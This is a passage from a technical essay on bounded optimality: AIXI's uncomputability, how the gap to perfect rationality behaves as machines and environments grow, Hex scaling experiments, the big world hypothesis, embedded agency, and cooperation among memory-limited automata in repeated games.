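The discussion so far has assumed that the designer knows the problem. Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent for a designer who does not know which environment the agent will face. It assigns a positive probability to every environment whose behaviour a program can generate, or at least approximate from below, and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. As percepts arrive, it revises these probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is therefore the perfectly rational agent function for one extremely broad task environment.

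*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that no program computes AIXI's choices. Suppose a program did. Then a computable environment could run a copy of it, give no reward while the agent acts as the copy predicts, and give full reward at every step after the agent first deviates. AIXI assigns this environment some positive weight $w$. AIXI also learns to predict the rewards its own policy brings, so its expected value in this environment falls towards 0. But deviating would have an expected value of at least $w$, because with roughly that probability it leads to full reward forever. Once AIXI's expected value is below $w$, it must deviate from the program, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices. Lattimore and Hutter used the same type of environment against computable learning agents.

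Uncomputability comes in degrees. A function is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, though the program never indicates that it has settled. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. They ask how far AIXI and similar agents meet this condition.

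If the designer knows the environment and a program can compute its probabilities and the discounting, a program can find a policy within any margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. It looks ahead until the remaining rewards can add at most $\varepsilon/2$, then calculates backward from that point. The exactly optimal policy is only limit computable, because a program that calculates the values of two equally good actions more and more precisely can never conclude that they are equal. Allowing a small loss avoids this difficulty.

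AIXI poses a further difficulty because some of the programs that generate its possible environments stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which an agent chooses between a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further rewards. Under the original definition, the agent takes the tiny reward. They propose a revised definition that counts every reward the agent receives, under which some policy within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI is limit computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also contains a version of this result for every prior that a program can approximate from below. Leike and Hutter show that under the original definition with discounting, for some choices of the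 universal machine that sets AIXI's prior and some $\varepsilon$, no policy within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI is limit computable.

### A new table for every machine, or one program for all

AIXI with the revised definition satisfies the assumptions that the lookup-table proof makes about the task, so the value of the best program approaches AIXI's value as machines get larger. This seems to conflict with the fact that no program computes AIXI.

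Leike and Hutter's discussion of agents with a fixed lifetime shows why convergence is compatible with uncomputability. If only the first $m$ interactions matter, there are finitely many policies, and the best one can be written as a finite table, so some program contains it. But no program can take $m$ as input, return the right policy for every $m$, and stop. The convergence proof requires only that each table exists, not that there is a method for finding it.

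Under the revised definition, a single program can approach AIXI as machines get faster. Two artificial tasks show when this is possible. In one, the agent must state at step $t$ whether program number $t$, started without input, ever stops. Each correct answer earns a discounted reward. A table of the first $T$ answers takes $T$ bits, so the gap closes as memory grows if each machine can have its own table. A single program can also close the gap. At each step it runs program $t$ for as long as the machine allows, then answers "stops" if program $t$ has stopped and "never stops" otherwise. Every program that stops does so after finitely many instructions, so on a fast enough machine with enough memory the first $T$ answers are all correct. But no algorithm can compute the necessary speed for every $T$, because it would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

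In the other task, the agent must state whether program $t$ stops on every possible input. Tables close the gap as before, but no single program does. If one did, each of its answers would be correct on all sufficiently fast machines. Running it on faster and faster machines would then be a way to settle on the right answer by revising guesses, and computability theorists have proved that no such method exists for this question. The designer needs a new table for every larger machine and cannot obtain it by computing for longer. Russell and Subramanian's definitions allow such a task, since an environment's transition rule can be any function.

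Leike and Hutter's revised AIXI resembles the halting task. As a single program gets more time per step, its first $T$ choices settle on nearly optimal ones, but for some versions of AIXI's prior no computable function of $T$ bounds the time this takes. The original definition with discounting can be as bad as the other task. The lookup-table proof also fails for it, because that proof needs later actions to matter less, and under this definition a late action that ends the environment cancels all earlier rewards.

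Hutter also proposed a computable substitute, AIXItl, which does at least as well as the provably best agent whose program is at most $l$ bits long and runs for at most $t$ steps per decision. AIXItl takes time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. This corresponds to the $2^n$ row of the table at the start of this section, so a machine a thousand times faster can compete with programs ten bits longer.

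### What a designer can do with such a result

The convergence claim implies that, in a fixed environment, limits on computing alone do not keep the best programs permanently below perfect rationality. It does not help a designer choose between two programs or decide whether a faster machine is worth its price, because the claim would still hold if the gap stayed the same until machines were 10<sup>300</sup> times faster and only then closed.

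More specific results can answer such questions. The formula for the mail sorter with a time penalty lets one weigh the value of a tenfold speed-up against its cost. Hutter gives explicit instructions for building his algorithm, but its additive constant makes it impractical. He ends his paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs usually leads to programs that are fast or slow on inputs of practical size. Levin's search, matrix multiplication and his own algorithm suggested to him that it leads to slow ones, though he allowed that people might not have found better ones yet.

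Ideal algorithms have nonetheless led to some practical results. Hutter notes that researchers have used Levin's search to solve rather difficult machine-learning problems despite its constant factor, and Leike and Hutter report that AIXI inspired some impressive applications. In both cases, the benefit came from adapting the idea rather than running the ideal algorithm on a fast enough machine. Russell and Subramanian expected the details of the best programs to be "rather arcane" and expected learning to play a large part in discovering them.

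A designer who doesn't know how fast the gap closes can still measure a program's score at several speeds, but a score that has stopped rising is poor evidence that the gap has closed. In the halting task, the score can stay flat through many successive thousandfold speed-ups and then rise because one more long-running program halts.

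## What happens when the environment grows along with the machine

The convergence proof improves the machine and leaves the task alone. In practice people often change both. A post office that buys a faster mail sorter may also send it more letters, worse handwriting or a second alphabet. To cover such cases, write the gap to perfect rationality as a function of the machine's speed $s$ and the environment's complexity $n$:

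$$G(s, n) = V(f_{\text{opt}}, \mathbf{E}_n) - B(sM, \mathbf{E}_n)$$

$\mathbf{E}_n$ is the task environment at complexity $n$, $f_{\text{opt}}$ is the perfectly rational agent function for $\mathbf{E}_n$, and $B(sM, \mathbf{E}_n)$ is the value in $\mathbf{E}_n$ of the best program for a machine $s$ times as fast as $M$. We assume that a faster machine also has all the memory it needs, except when discussing memory itself.

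### Which one grows faster

The gap tends to 0 under the five conditions of the proof if speed grows while complexity stays fixed, but it can become as large as the utility function allows if complexity grows while speed stays fixed. For example, if the task is to sort a whole list within one minute for a score of 1, the gap is 0 once the machine is fast enough for the list, and 1 once the list is too long for the machine to read in time.

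When both grow, one needs to know how much speed each level of complexity demands. Let $S(n, \epsilon)$ be the lowest speed at which the gap is at most $\epsilon$. A faster machine never has a larger gap. So if the machine has speed $s(n)$ by the time the complexity reaches $n$, the gap tends to 0 exactly when, for every $\epsilon > 0$,

$$s(n) \ge S(n, \epsilon) \quad \text{for all sufficiently large } n.$$

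The convergence theorem implies that $S(n, \epsilon)$ is finite for each $n$, but nothing about how fast it grows with $n$.

In the mail-sorting task with a penalty for time, one can work it out. Suppose that at complexity $n$ every level of accuracy takes $n$ times as much computing. After $t$ seconds of thought, the net value is

$$1 - e^{-0.2st/n} - 0.01t.$$

Speed and complexity enter only through the ratio $s/n$, so the earlier formula for the gap still applies with $s/n$ in place of $s$:

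$$G(s, n) = \frac{0.05\,n}{s}\left(1 + \ln\frac{20s}{n}\right)$$

This holds as long as $s/n$ is at least 1/20. Below that, the best program acts immediately and scores 0. The table gives the best net value for tasks that get harder at different rates.

| Each time the machine gets 10 times faster, the task gets | Speed 1 | Speed 10 | Speed 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no harder | 0.800 | 0.969 | 0.996 |
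| about 3.2 times harder | 0.800 | 0.919 | 0.969 |
| 10 times harder | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 100 times harder | 0.800 | 0.153 | 0 |

In the second row the gap still closes, but it takes a hundredfold speed-up to get the same gain as a tenfold speed-up in the first row. In the last row, when the machine is a hundred times faster than the original, the best program no longer deliberates at all.

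The ratio happens to be the right measure here, but it is misleading for other tasks. The agent that has to recite $n$ random bits with $m$ bits of memory succeeds with probability at most $2^{m-n}$. If its memory is always ten bits short, $m/n$ approaches 1 as both grow, but the probability never exceeds 1 in 1,024. If its memory is always 1 per cent short, the probability tends to 0, because the shortage grows with $n$, from ten bits at a length of 1,000 to a hundred bits at 10,000.

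A program can also have a gap of 0 and still almost always fail. If the agent must name all of $n$ hidden coins correctly, the perfectly rational agent function succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, and so does a program that always answers "heads". The gap is 0 at every $n$, but the probability of success approaches 0 as $n$ grows.

### When the clock of the environment speeds up too

Russell and Subramanian remark that slowing the environment would help a program as much as a faster machine. Conversely, speeding up the environment cancels the gain from a faster machine. Suppose the machine runs $k$ times faster and so does everything around it, including the arrival of letters, the deadlines and the taxi meter. The machine then carries out as many instructions between percepts as before, so every program gives the same action at each step and the environment passes through the same states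 in the same order. If utility depends on those states and not on an outside clock that kept its old pace, every program has the same value as before, and so does the perfectly rational agent function, so the gap between them does not change.

The mail-sorting formula confirms this. A penalty of 0.01 per second becomes $0.01k$ per second, and the net value is $1 - e^{-0.2kt} - 0.01kt$. The best program stops after $15/k$ seconds instead of 15, but its accuracy is still 0.95 and its net value is still 0.80.

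This weakens the case for programs that are only asymptotically bounded optimal (ABO), which are supposed to catch up when given a faster machine. In the earlier example with an uncertain deadline, the universal program did worse than the best program on $M$, but beat it when run on $4M$. If deadlines also come four times sooner, the universal program loses that advantage and scores 0.16 on $4M$, the same as it did on $M$, while the best program for $4M$ scores 0.25. A designer who accepts a constant factor in the hope that faster hardware will make up for it is assuming that the environment will not speed up as much as the hardware does.

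### Hex on larger and larger boards

For most tasks, $S(n, \epsilon)$ is unknown because nobody knows what the perfectly rational agent would score. Small board games are an exception. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9 cells, so Jones could measure how far his own players fell short of perfect play. He could also make the game harder by enlarging the board.

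Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns a game by playing against itself. A search through possible moves improves each of the network's choices, and the network then learns from these stronger games. Jones varied the length of training and the size of the networks, from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other for 1,024 games per pair, and gave each an Elo rating. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. He set the rating of perfect play at zero. Over 128 games, his best players were level with MoHex.

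On every board, the best rating that a given amount of training compute could buy followed the same pattern. Too little compute bought nothing better than random play. Beyond that, each tenfold increase added about 500 points until the players reached perfection. At the same compute, each step up in board size cost about 430 points, so perfect play took about 7 times as much compute for every extra row and column. Between the 3 × 3 and the 9 × 9 board there are six such steps, which makes a factor of about 118,000. (Jones also reports that the compute needed to improve on random play at all rises fourfold per step. That figure is less secure, since the parameters he prints for his fitted curve imply about twofold.)

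By these numbers, a player with a fixed budget just large enough for perfect play on one board would be 430 points short of it on the next larger board. Under the Elo formula, it would win about 8 per cent of games against a perfect opponent there, instead of half, and less than 1 per cent one board further. If the budget grows fivefold per board, the player falls about 75 points further behind perfect play at each step, while with a tenfold increase it gains about 80 points a step until it plays perfectly.

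The factor of 7 is tiny compared with the growth of the game itself. Each cell is empty, black or white, so going from 64 cells to 81 multiplies the number of ways to fill the board by $3^{17}$, or about 129 million. Many of those positions never occur in a game, but the number that do still grows by far more than a factor of 7. The number of states in an environment is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a good agent needs.

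Jones found no sudden jumps in performance as compute or board size increased, unlike in the recitation task, where the last ten bits of memory account for nearly all the improvement. Curves he fitted only to the small boards also predicted the results on the larger ones, and the prediction error fell exponentially as he included more small boards. He acknowledged that this smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

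The compute in these experiments went into training, which the convergence claim does not count. Jones also varied the compute used during play, letting the search examine between 1 and 512 positions per move. On the 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute made up for a roughly fifteenfold reduction in compute during play, down to the minimum of one position per move. He had expected that improving play would take much less compute during play than in training, and was surprised that the trade-off was so simple. His explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play over all of them.

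Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The same happens in a game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. That game is close to Ortega and Braun's urn, from which the agent keeps the best of several random draws. Jones treated the resemblance as a coincidence until someone found it in other games.

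These experiments are small by current standards. Training a 9 × 9 player to near-perfection took one graphics card a little under three hours. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros later found that strength increases with compute in much the same way in Connect Four and Pentago, and also with the size of the neural network. Their results make it less likely that Hex is a special case for the effect of compute, but the evidence for the factor of 7 per board size still comes only from Hex. If that factor held beyond 9 × 9, an 11 × 11 board would need 49 times the compute, but MoHex could no longer be used to verify that the resulting play was perfect.

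### The big world hypothesis

In Hex, the experimenter fixes the board, so an agent with a large enough budget can master it. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, expect that outside such games the world will remain too large for the agent to master, a view they call the big world hypothesis in a short 2024 paper. According to a summary of an earlier talk by Javed from the Alberta research institute Amii (2023), the world in many problems is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which cannot represent the optimal policy even with infinite data. Infinite data would remove any ignorance about the environment, so the remaining shortfall comes from limited capacity, which is the kind of shortfall $G(s, n)$ measures.

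In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that the world is far more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents. In a conversation, for example, what is going on in one person's mind matters to the other. If a world holds a thousand agents of similar size, it is at least a thousand times more complex than each of them. Cheaper computing doesn't change that ratio when every agent gets it. Javed goes further and calls the world infinitely big, with infinitely many things to learn.

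An infinite number of states in the environment does not by itself keep the gap open, because the five conditions of the proof put no limit on that number. So the hypothesis doesn't contradict the theorem. It is an estimate that real machines are far below $S(n, \epsilon)$ for any small $\epsilon$ and have no prospect of reaching it.

That estimate needs more than the premise that the agent cannot represent the optimal policy. As the mail-sorting task showed, the gap can shrink to zero even if no machine behaves exactly like the perfectly rational agent. The hypothesis matters for value only if the approximations are bad. Sutton predicts that they "will be severe" and supports this with examples, but neither he nor Javed measures how much value a larger agent would gain.

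The interviewer objects that several companies have trained self-driving cars mostly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed replies that engineers had to repeatedly compare the simulator with real roads and correct it, so the method works only where one can hire a large team to do this. Sutton adds that any simulation is tiny compared with the world, and that something unexpected will still happen once the car is on the road. In terms of the gap, training in a simulator looks for the best program for a small environment, which does not show how well that program would do in the large one. Their case is plausible for driving, though both men have an interest in it because they founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

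### Why a small agent should keep learning

Sutton concludes from the hypothesis that an agent unable to hold a good policy for the whole world should hold one for the part it is in, and replace that policy when it moves to another part.

Suppose a robot lives in a building with 1,000 rooms, each with a door code between 0 and 9 that never changes. It spends 100 days in a room and then moves to another at random. Each day it gets one attempt at the door and scores a point if the code is right. A robot that can store all the codes, which takes about 3,300 bits, scores 1 per day and has nothing left to learn. If there is space for only ten codes, the designer could store the codes of ten rooms and have the robot guess in the others, which averages about 0.11 per day. Alternatively, the robot can start each stay by trying 0, then 1, and so on, and remember the digit that worked until it leaves.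 It then fails on 4.5 days per stay on average and scores 0.955 per day.

The small robot does far better if it keeps learning and forgetting, even though the building never changes. This depends on the robot staying in each room for a long time. If it changed rooms every day, it could not use what it had just learned, and its performance would return to about 0.11.

Russell and Subramanian raised this possibility in 1995. They wrote that if an agent's program is not large enough, there may be no best configuration that stays largely stable, and the agent will have to adapt to a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. Javed went further in his talk, arguing that learning algorithms that work well for networks with more than enough parameters can fail when the world is much bigger than the agent. He recommended algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning.

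To test such algorithms, researchers need environments that behave like big worlds. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) describe a small agent that must take in, keep and discard the right information. They find existing test environments unsatisfactory, partly because these change in unnatural ways, and propose two conditions for better ones. The agent's finite capacity should limit its performance, and an agent that stops learning should do worse than it could. The building with 1,000 rooms meets both conditions for the small robot and neither for the robot with 3,300 bits to spare. Any fixed test environment to which the convergence theorem applies has the same defect, because a large enough agent closes the gap to perfect rationality to within any chosen margin and then gains almost nothing from more capacity.

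One way around this is to cap the amount of information an agent may hold, as Kumar and several co-workers did in 2023. This amounts to fixing the machine and letting only the environment vary. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such a cap is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases, and that it gives up the benefits of making agents larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. They instead look for a setting in which an agent of any size is too small.

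### Agents whose computer is part of the environment

Their answer is to put the agent's computer inside the environment. The 1995 definitions keep the two apart, but a real computer takes up space, draws power and can break. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who can act on his universe from outside, with Emmy, who is part of hers. Emmy is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts with complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that conflict with observation, but Emmy has no room for even one correct hypothesis. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* adds that a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include the agent in full detail, so the self-model would be as big as the whole agent.

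The convergence proof requires the same environment for every machine. If the machine is part of the environment, replacing it with a faster one changes the environment, so the first of the five conditions fails, largely regardless of how big the world is. How much this matters depends on how strongly the machine affects what the utility function measures. For example, a chess computer warms the room slightly, but its utility function doesn't measure room temperature.

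Lewandowski and colleagues build their version from environments like Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The same rule applies everywhere, and the grid can carry out any computation. A finite region of it can therefore serve as an agent, with some cells for its inputs, some for its outputs and the rest for its internal state. The agent can have any finite size, and the grid is always larger. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, under a condition on where its inputs lie, such an agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states. They also prove that the size of its internal state limits its capacity, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs it can never produce.

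The last result is weaker than it may seem. Every finite machine has agent functions it cannot produce, as the one-bit agent with 8 megabytes of memory showed, but this does no harm if it can produce the best one. The endless grid does not guarantee a loss either. In the Game of Life, influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so only the $(2T+1)^2$ cells within distance $T$ of a given cell can affect it in the next $T$ steps. For 100 steps, that is 40,401 cells. An agent that discounts the future cares mostly about a limited number of steps, and only a finite patch of the world can affect it during those steps.

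To get an objective that keeps every agent stretched, Lewandowski and colleagues introduce one of their own, which they call interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity $\mathbb{K}$, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. If $b_{\text{past}}$ is the record of the agent's inputs and outputs so far and $b_{\text{future}}$ is the record over the next $T$ steps, the agent's interactivity is

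$$\mathbb{K}(b_{\text{future}}) - \mathbb{K}(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}}),$$

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that prints the future record when it has the past one as input. An agent that repeats one action for ever scores close to 0, because a short program prints its future without any help. One that acts on coin flips also scores close to 0, because its past is no help in predicting it. An agent that recites a thousand random bits it has just received gets a score near 1,000, but it needs about a thousand bits of memory to do so. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between two bounds that depend on its capacity.

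Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable in general, so for experiments they replace it with prediction error. The agent has a predictor of its own future inputs and outputs, and its score is the extra error it would make if the predictor stopped learning now. The agent therefore does well by seeking experience that it cannot yet predict but can learn to. They prove that this objective meets both conditions for a big world, namely that an agent's finite capacity limits its score and that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

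The second half of that theorem follows more from the choice of objective than from the size of any world. They note that an agent whose predictor stops changing has zero interactivity, because the score compares the learning predictor with a frozen one. An agent with an ordinary utility function, such as the robot that knows all 1,000 codes, can stop learning without losing any utility. Interactivity also has no fixed ceiling, because the possible score rises with capacity, so larger and larger agents have no single value of perfect rationality to approach. In this setting, the environment grows with the machine by construction.

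Their experiment is the extreme case, in which the agent observes only its own actions. The policy was a deep neural network with either the usual nonlinear ReLU units or purely linear ones. The linear networks sustained their interactivity, with actions that followed a slowly changing wave, while the ReLU networks collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped a lot. These results show that it matters which learning algorithm gets the extra capacity, but they come from a synthetic task with no outside world. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity can also learn any behaviour that needs no more than that level, including behaviour that maximises ordinary rewards. If so, interactivity would also be informative about external tasks. They have not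 proved this, and they describe the underlying idea that interactivity measures adaptability as speculative and philosophical.

### How much of the world affects the score

Enlarging an environment does not always make it harder for the agent. Adding a million coins that the agent never sees and that don't affect its utility multiplies the number of possible states by $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, but changes neither the best program nor its value. Similarly, the thermostat made of bent metal does well in a city of millions because its score depends on the temperature of one room. The size of an environment matters only through its effect on $S(n, \epsilon)$, the speed needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best possible score.

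The same reply considerably weakens the argument about self-models. Suppose a program controls the cooling of a data centre that includes its own computer. To do this well, it has to know how much heat its computer gives off, which is a single number, but it doesn't need a copy of its own memory. A program can even contain a full description of its own code, as self-printing programs do. It cannot hold a separate copy of everything in its memory at each moment, but few tasks would benefit from one.

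How far this reply applies depends on how broad the utility function is. *General agents need world models* examines how accurate a picture of the environment an agent needs for a given level of ability. Its central theorem shows that an agent needs a world model if its shortfall from the best possible performance stays within a bound across a sufficiently varied set of simple goals. An agent with one narrow job can ignore most of the world, but an agent that has to be ready for almost any job, the kind Sutton and Javed have in mind, can ignore much less.

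### Harder tasks by choice

Some of the growth in complexity comes from whoever assigns the work. When the mail sorter's machine becomes ten times faster, the sorter's best net value on the old letters rises from 0.80 to 0.969. If the post office instead assigns letters that are ten times harder to read, the value per letter stays at the original 0.80. The post office will prefer the hard letters once each is worth about 21 per cent more than an easy one, since 0.969 is 1.21 times 0.80.

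Someone who looks only at the current workload would then see a score of 0.80 on each new machine and might conclude that sorters had stopped improving, or that perfect rationality was out of reach. On the original letters, though, the gap would have kept closing, as the theorem predicts. Designers of AI tests create the same appearance when they replace a test that systems have mastered with a harder one. Separating the two effects requires continuing to run the old task on the new machines.

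Jones also chose the size of his boards, and he could have stopped at 3 × 3, where perfect play takes little computation. The post office can refuse the second alphabet, but it can't control how people write their addresses, and a company that trades against other companies can't control which machines they buy.

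## Environments that contain other computing agents

When a company buys a faster trading machine, its rivals may change how they trade in response. The convergence proof excludes this possibility by assuming that two machines that act alike get the same score. But a rival who knows which machine the company bought may respond differently to each, even if both would make identical trades.

### An opponent who never changes

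An opponent with a fixed strategy is simply part of the environment, like the grandmasters in the chess example, and the convergence proof applies.

The prisoner's dilemma shows this on a small scale. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, a set of lecture slides by Yue and Mengrui, uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Within a round, defecting therefore earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

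Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the opponent plays tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. (This strategy won a tournament of 14 strategies that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980.)

| Plan against tit for tat | Rounds 1–8 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 3 each | 3 | 3 | 30 |
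| Defect in round 10 only | 3 each | 3 | 4 | 31 |
| Defect in rounds 9 and 10 | 3 each | 4 | 1 | 29 |
| Defect throughout | 4, then 1 each | 1 | 1 | 13 |

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, defecting before the last round gains one point but loses three in the next round, so the perfectly rational plan is to defect only in round 10. This requires counting the rounds. Game theorists often model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state determines a move, and the opponent's reply determines the next state. Tit for tat needs two states. As long as the opponent cooperates, an automaton with fewer than ten states must have returned to an earlier state by round 10. It then repeats the move it made there, so it cannot defect for the first time in round 10. The best score is therefore 30 with up to nine states and 31,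 the perfectly rational score, with ten or more.

### An opponent whose memory grows too

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match, and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the players repeat this forever, and each player's score is their average points per round. Before the game, each player picks an automaton, possibly at random, from those that fit in their memory.

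A player with unlimited memory wins in the long run against any opponent with limited memory. For example, if the opponent is an automaton with ten states and two moves, there are about 10<sup>24</sup> ways to specify it. The unlimited player can track which of these fit the moves so far and predict the move most of them would make next. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the player makes at most 79 wrong predictions. After the last one, it wins every round.

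When both memories grow, however, Ben-Porath (1993) proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that the value of such a game tends to its value when played once, which is 0 for matching pennies, even if one player's number of states is a polynomial in the other's. Neyman's survey of this field, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives a proof in which the player with the smaller memory, of $n$ states, chooses $n$ random moves and repeats them endlessly. To exploit the repetition, the opponent has to remember $n$ random bits, which takes about $2^n$ states, as in the recitation task. An opponent with slightly more states than that can push the smaller player's average payoff towards −1, the worst possible.

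A machine with $m$ bits of memory has up to $2^m$ states, so tripling its memory cubes that number, which is a polynomial advantage. In the limit, a constant-factor advantage in memory does not help here. If both players' machines keep growing at a similar rate, each player scores about 0, while a perfectly rational player would average 1 against the same opponent. The gap stays near 1 however large the machines become. As in the previous section, the task gets harder as the machine improves, here because the opponent's machine also grows.

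### Cooperation among players with limited memory

When both players choose their strategies in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. Suppose Ann and Bob have unlimited memory and are in equilibrium. If Ann might cooperate in the last round where either of them might, she could instead defect in that round and every later one. She would gain a point at once and lose nothing afterwards, since Bob defects in all later rounds anyway. Her original strategy was therefore not a best reply. In every equilibrium, both players defect throughout and score 10 points each, instead of the 30 they would score by always cooperating.

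In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both players to play tit for tat if each has between two and nine states, because neither can count ten rounds. For a game of $N$ rounds, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the condition as $2 \le k < N$, where $k$ is the number of states each player has.

The mathematician Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can survive with far more memory. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, stated the theorem for memories bounded by powers of the number of rounds $T$. For every positive whole number $k$ and every sufficiently large $T$, if both players' numbers of states lie between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within $1/k$ of the cooperative payoff. His survey gives a later, more general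 theorem, which limits only the smaller memory, $m_1$. Near-cooperation remains an equilibrium as $T$ grows if

$$m_1 \to \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\log m_1}{T} \to 0.$$

Yannakakis and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On complexity as bounded rationality (extended abstract)*, supplied a proof with an explicit constant, which the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports. For a game of $n$ rounds, if at least one player has fewer than $2^{c_\epsilon n}$ states, where

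$$c_\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon}{12(1+\epsilon)},$$

then for sufficiently large $n$ there is an equilibrium in which both players average more than $3 - \epsilon$ points per round. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ the constant is about 0.0076. In a game of 10,000 rounds, if that is long enough for the theorem to apply, one player may have up to about 75 bits of memory.

The proof works by filling up the players' memories. *Rationality and Complexity*, another set of lecture slides, outlines the steps:

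1. Each player opens with a random sequence of moves, which serves as a "business card".
2. They spend as many rounds again evening out the difference in score that the exchange has produced.
3. They cooperate for a while, then each plays back a combination of the two cards to prove that they remember both. They repeat this step until the game ends.
4. If either player deviates, the other defects from then on.

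To count the rounds and defect at the end, a player needs states that the cards already take up. The cards must be about as long, in bits, as the memory to fill it, so exchanging them takes up a small part of the game only if the memory in bits is small compared with the number of rounds. This explains the form of the bound.

### More memory in a game of fixed length

If both players have at least $2^{n-1}$ states, they defect in every round of the only equilibrium, according to *Computer Science and Game Theory*. One can see why this number is enough. A strategy that always defects in the last round needs a single state for that round. For the earlier rounds it needs at most one state for each sequence of moves the opponent may have made so far, which adds up to

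$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-2} = 2^{n-1} - 1.$$

With $2^{n-1}$ states, each player can therefore carry out every deviation that the argument for unlimited players uses.

This number is huge for long games, but the memory it represents is small. For 100 rounds, $2^{99}$ states correspond to 99 bits, or a little over 12 bytes. For the 8-megabyte computer in the earlier examples, the bound with $\epsilon = 0.1$ guarantees near-cooperation only in games of almost 9 billion rounds. Neyman describes his bounds on memory as "possibly very large", which is true of the number of states but not of the memory in bits.

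Near-cooperation therefore remains possible however large the memory becomes, provided the number of rounds grows fast enough with it. If the number of rounds stays fixed, as the convergence claim requires, players with growing memory end up behaving exactly like perfectly rational ones, and their payoff falls from 3 per round to 1.

The theorems show only that cooperation is possible when memory is limited, because both players always defecting is an equilibrium at every memory size. The general result in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* covers nearly every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least 1, so it is a poor predictor of what they will do. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such equilibria depend on patterns so complicated that they exhaust the machine, and that they collapse under any noise. One misread move in a business card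 would trigger punishment. Yue and Mengrui also call the theorem "fragile", because a player can get more with a larger automaton.

### An upgrade that lowers the buyer's payoff

Suppose in the ten-round game Ann has at least 512 ($2^9$) states and Bob has between two and eight, and each knows how many the other has. In one equilibrium, Bob plays tit for tat. Ann cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, and if Bob ever defects, she defects from then on. Bob would gain by defecting in round 9, just before Ann does, but he has too few states to count that far.

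| Situation | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has 2 to 8 states | 31 | 27 |
| Bob upgrades in secret, and Ann plays as before | 25 | 29 |
| Bob upgrades to at least 512 states, and Ann knows it | 10 | 10 |

If the upgrade is secret, Ann's strategy stays the same and Bob's best score rises, as the convergence theorem predicts. If Ann knows about it, the upgrade lowers Bob's score by 17 points. His new machine could still run tit for tat, but if Ann expected that and played accordingly, he would gain by defecting in round 9, and she knows this. The convergence proof relies on a faster machine's ability to imitate a slower one to show that value never falls. Bob's new machine can imitate his old one perfectly, but his payoff still falls because Ann responds to the machine he owns.

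(Bob's payoff need not fall. If he and Ann were already defecting throughout, the upgrade would make no difference.)

A player can benefit from having a small memory if it can prove the limit to its opponent. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet studied repeated games between an opponent of unlimited rationality and a player limited to finite automata. They found that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other does, and that the weaker player can sometimes exploit this to "blackmail" the stronger. Suppose two players can share 10 dollars each day if they agree on the split, and get nothing otherwise. If one of them can only ever demand 9 dollars, the other does best to accept 1. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, they found no such advantage. However large a finite automaton the weaker player chooses,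 the unlimited player can hold it to the amount it could guarantee itself against any opponent.

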